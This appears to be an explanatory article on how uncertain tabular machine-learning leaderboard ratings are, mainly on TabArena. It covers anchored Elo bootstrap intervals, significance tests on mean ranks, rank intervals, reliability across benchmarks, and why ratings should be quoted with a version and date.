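The default random forest has an interval of +0/−0 in the launch table because it is the anchor, and every bootstrap round resets its rating to 1000. Its results still vary from round to round. If a redrawn set of datasets suits the random forest, all the other ratings drop, so their intervals include its uncertainty. Under the estimate that assumes independent matches, this uncertainty accounts for at least half of the variance in most of the other ratings.

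evaluma's example shows how large the effect can be. Without an anchor, model C's interval is 601 to 1170. With model B fixed at 1000, B's interval disappears and C's stretches from −1093 to 953. B won nearly all its matches, so its strength is very uncertain, and every gap measured from B is uncertain too.

*Thinking in Depth* gives the random forest an interval of +55/−66, so it evidently didn't reset the anchor in each round. Its intervals for the other entries therefore exclude the random forest's uncertainty, but most are still much wider than at launch.

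Someone choosing between RealMLP and TabM needs to know the gap between their ratings, not how either compares with a random forest. That gap is the same whichever model is the anchor, but its uncertainty can't be determined from the intervals around the two ratings.

### Overlapping intervals

*Seldon TFM family* notes that Seldon's interval on TabArena overlaps those of the three entries above it. Two ratings can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so the overlap alone does not show that the differences could be luck. Suppose two ratings are each uncertain by 25 points and their errors are unrelated. One is unlikely to be far too high while the other is far too low, so the gap is uncertain by 25 × √2, or about 35 points, instead of 50. A gap of 40 points would then be significant, even though the intervals overlap.

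In practice, the errors in the two ratings are related because both ratings come from the same datasets. Two near-copies of a model do well and badly on the same datasets, so the gap between them can be quite certain even if neither rating is. For two specialists with opposite strengths, the gap is less certain than their separate intervals suggest. A bootstrap can account for this if one records the gap in every round and reports the middle 95% of those gaps.

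Seldon, for example, wins only 32% of its comparisons against LimiX-2-1016, the leader, when datasets are counted equally. If the two were evenly matched, a share that far from half would come up at most about 1% of the time over 51 datasets. The difference is therefore probably real, despite the overlap.

### TabArena's top group

Erickson and colleagues also ran significance tests on mean ranks, using each model's best version. They began with a Friedman test, which checks whether the mean ranks differ by more than they would if all the models were equally good. They then compared the models in pairs with a Nemenyi test. Two models differ significantly if the gap between their mean ranks exceeds

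critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

where k is the number of models, N is the number of datasets, and q comes from a statistical table. For 14 models and 51 datasets, q is about 3.35 at the 5% level, and the critical difference is 2.8 places. The threshold has to be high because 14 models make 91 pairs. If all the models were equally good and each pair had its own 5% test, four or five pairs would look significant by luck.

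The tests could not distinguish between the models in the top group, which always included at least one neural network and one gradient-boosted tree model, as well as TabPFNv2 and TabICL on the datasets they could handle. RealMLP's 17-point lead over TabM at launch is therefore no evidence that RealMLP is better. The two may still differ, because the tests can miss real differences and the result for a pair depends on which other models are included.

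A test of just two models can give a much clearer result. *TabPFN-3* compares its model with TabPFN-2.5 using a Wilcoxon test on their normalized scores across TabArena's datasets, and reports a p-value below 0.0001.

### Uncertainty about a model's place

Readers often care more about ranks than ratings, but an Elo interval doesn't convert directly into a range of ranks. Bootstrapping the ranks isn't always reliable either. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, bootstrap intervals for ranks on a single dataset contained the true ranks 98% of the time when all the models differed in quality, but only 66% of the time when some were equally good. Equally good models share a range of ranks, and the bootstrap intervals often missed part of it.

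The paper instead compares every pair of models on a dataset with a paired t-test, correcting for the number of tests. If 3 of a model's 43 rivals are significantly better and 30 are significantly worse, it ranks between 4th and 14th. To predict a model's rank on a new dataset, the method collects these ranges from all 51 datasets and cuts off roughly the most extreme quarter at each end. With the settings used for TabArena, the range is only guaranteed to contain the true rank at least 45% of the time.

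Adding datasets narrows an Elo interval because the interval describes uncertainty about an average. The range of ranks a model might get on a new dataset stays about as wide, since it mostly reflects how much the model's rank varies between datasets. Even a model with a very precise rating can therefore be unpredictable on a particular dataset.

### How reliable are rankings on other benchmarks?

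*Are Tabular Foundation Model Rankings Reliable?* examines rankings of up to 35 models on RelBench and DBInfer, two benchmarks built from databases of linked tables. The study uses average scores, not Elo ratings. The benchmarks have 14 datasets and 48 prediction tasks in total. Each dataset is a database with one or more tasks, so a task in these benchmarks plays the same role as a dataset in TabArena.

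Its method, generalizability theory, comes from measurement science and splits the variation in scores into several sources. Some models are better overall, some tasks are harder for everyone, and some models suit particular tasks, which is called interaction. The rest is sampling error. For an average over n tasks, the reliability of the ranking is, in simplified form,

reliability = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance/n + remaining error)

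Only 2 of the 14 datasets exceeded 0.80, the usual threshold in psychological testing. On rel-stack, one of the other 12, interaction made up 81.2% of the variance. Even if all the remaining variance came from overall differences between the models, a ranking would need 18 tasks to reach 0.80, and the 14 datasets average between three and four tasks each.

The study also found that removing 80% to 99% of the test items left the ranking nearly the same. On these benchmarks, adding tasks therefore makes rankings more reliable far more effectively than adding test cases to each task. These figures don't apply to TabArena, which averages over 51 datasets and counts wins. But interaction between model and dataset also makes a model's matches on one TabArena dataset go well or badly together, which is a large part of the reason for resampling whole datasets.

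### Why a rating needs a date

A bootstrap interval applies to one version of a leaderboard, and leaderboards change quickly. TabArena had 16 models at launch, 27 in June 2026 according to Tschalzev and colleagues, and 59 on November 16.

Adding new entries can change the rating gap between two existing ones. RealMLP led TabM by 17 points at launch and leads it by 57 in *Thinking in Depth*, with the same anchor and the same 51 datasets. The method of counting splits also changed, so the new entries may not be the only cause. The foundation model TabFM is rated 1883 in that paper's comparison of 37 entries and 1781 in Cheng and colleagues' list of 99.

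Removing or correcting a dataset also changes every rating. Erickson and colleagues call the launch version TabArena-v0.1 and plan to add tiny datasets, large datasets and datasets with non-random splits by version 1.0. Models change too, sometimes without a new name. In *Seldon TFM family*, "LimiX-2" refers to the 1016 checkpoint on TabArena and to an earlier one on TabBench. Anyone quoting a rating should therefore give the leaderboard's version and date, the datasets used, and the exact model version.

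Old ratings can often be recalculated. TabArena's code page, *A Living Benchmark for Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, describes small downloadable files of results from which the software generates its leaderboards. With these files, one can refit the ratings of two models against the same opponents. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* similarly rates its candidates against 68 fixed entries and reports only gaps within a single fit.

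Neuralk-AI keeps the field fixed on TabBench too. It first rates the 12 outside models among themselves, then rates each Seldon model against them. Adding a Seldon model can't change any other model's rating, but the ratings also don't reflect how the Seldon models do against one another. Seldon+ beats Seldon on 66% of TabBench datasets, but it is rated only 29 points higher, a gap that would normally mean winning on 54%.
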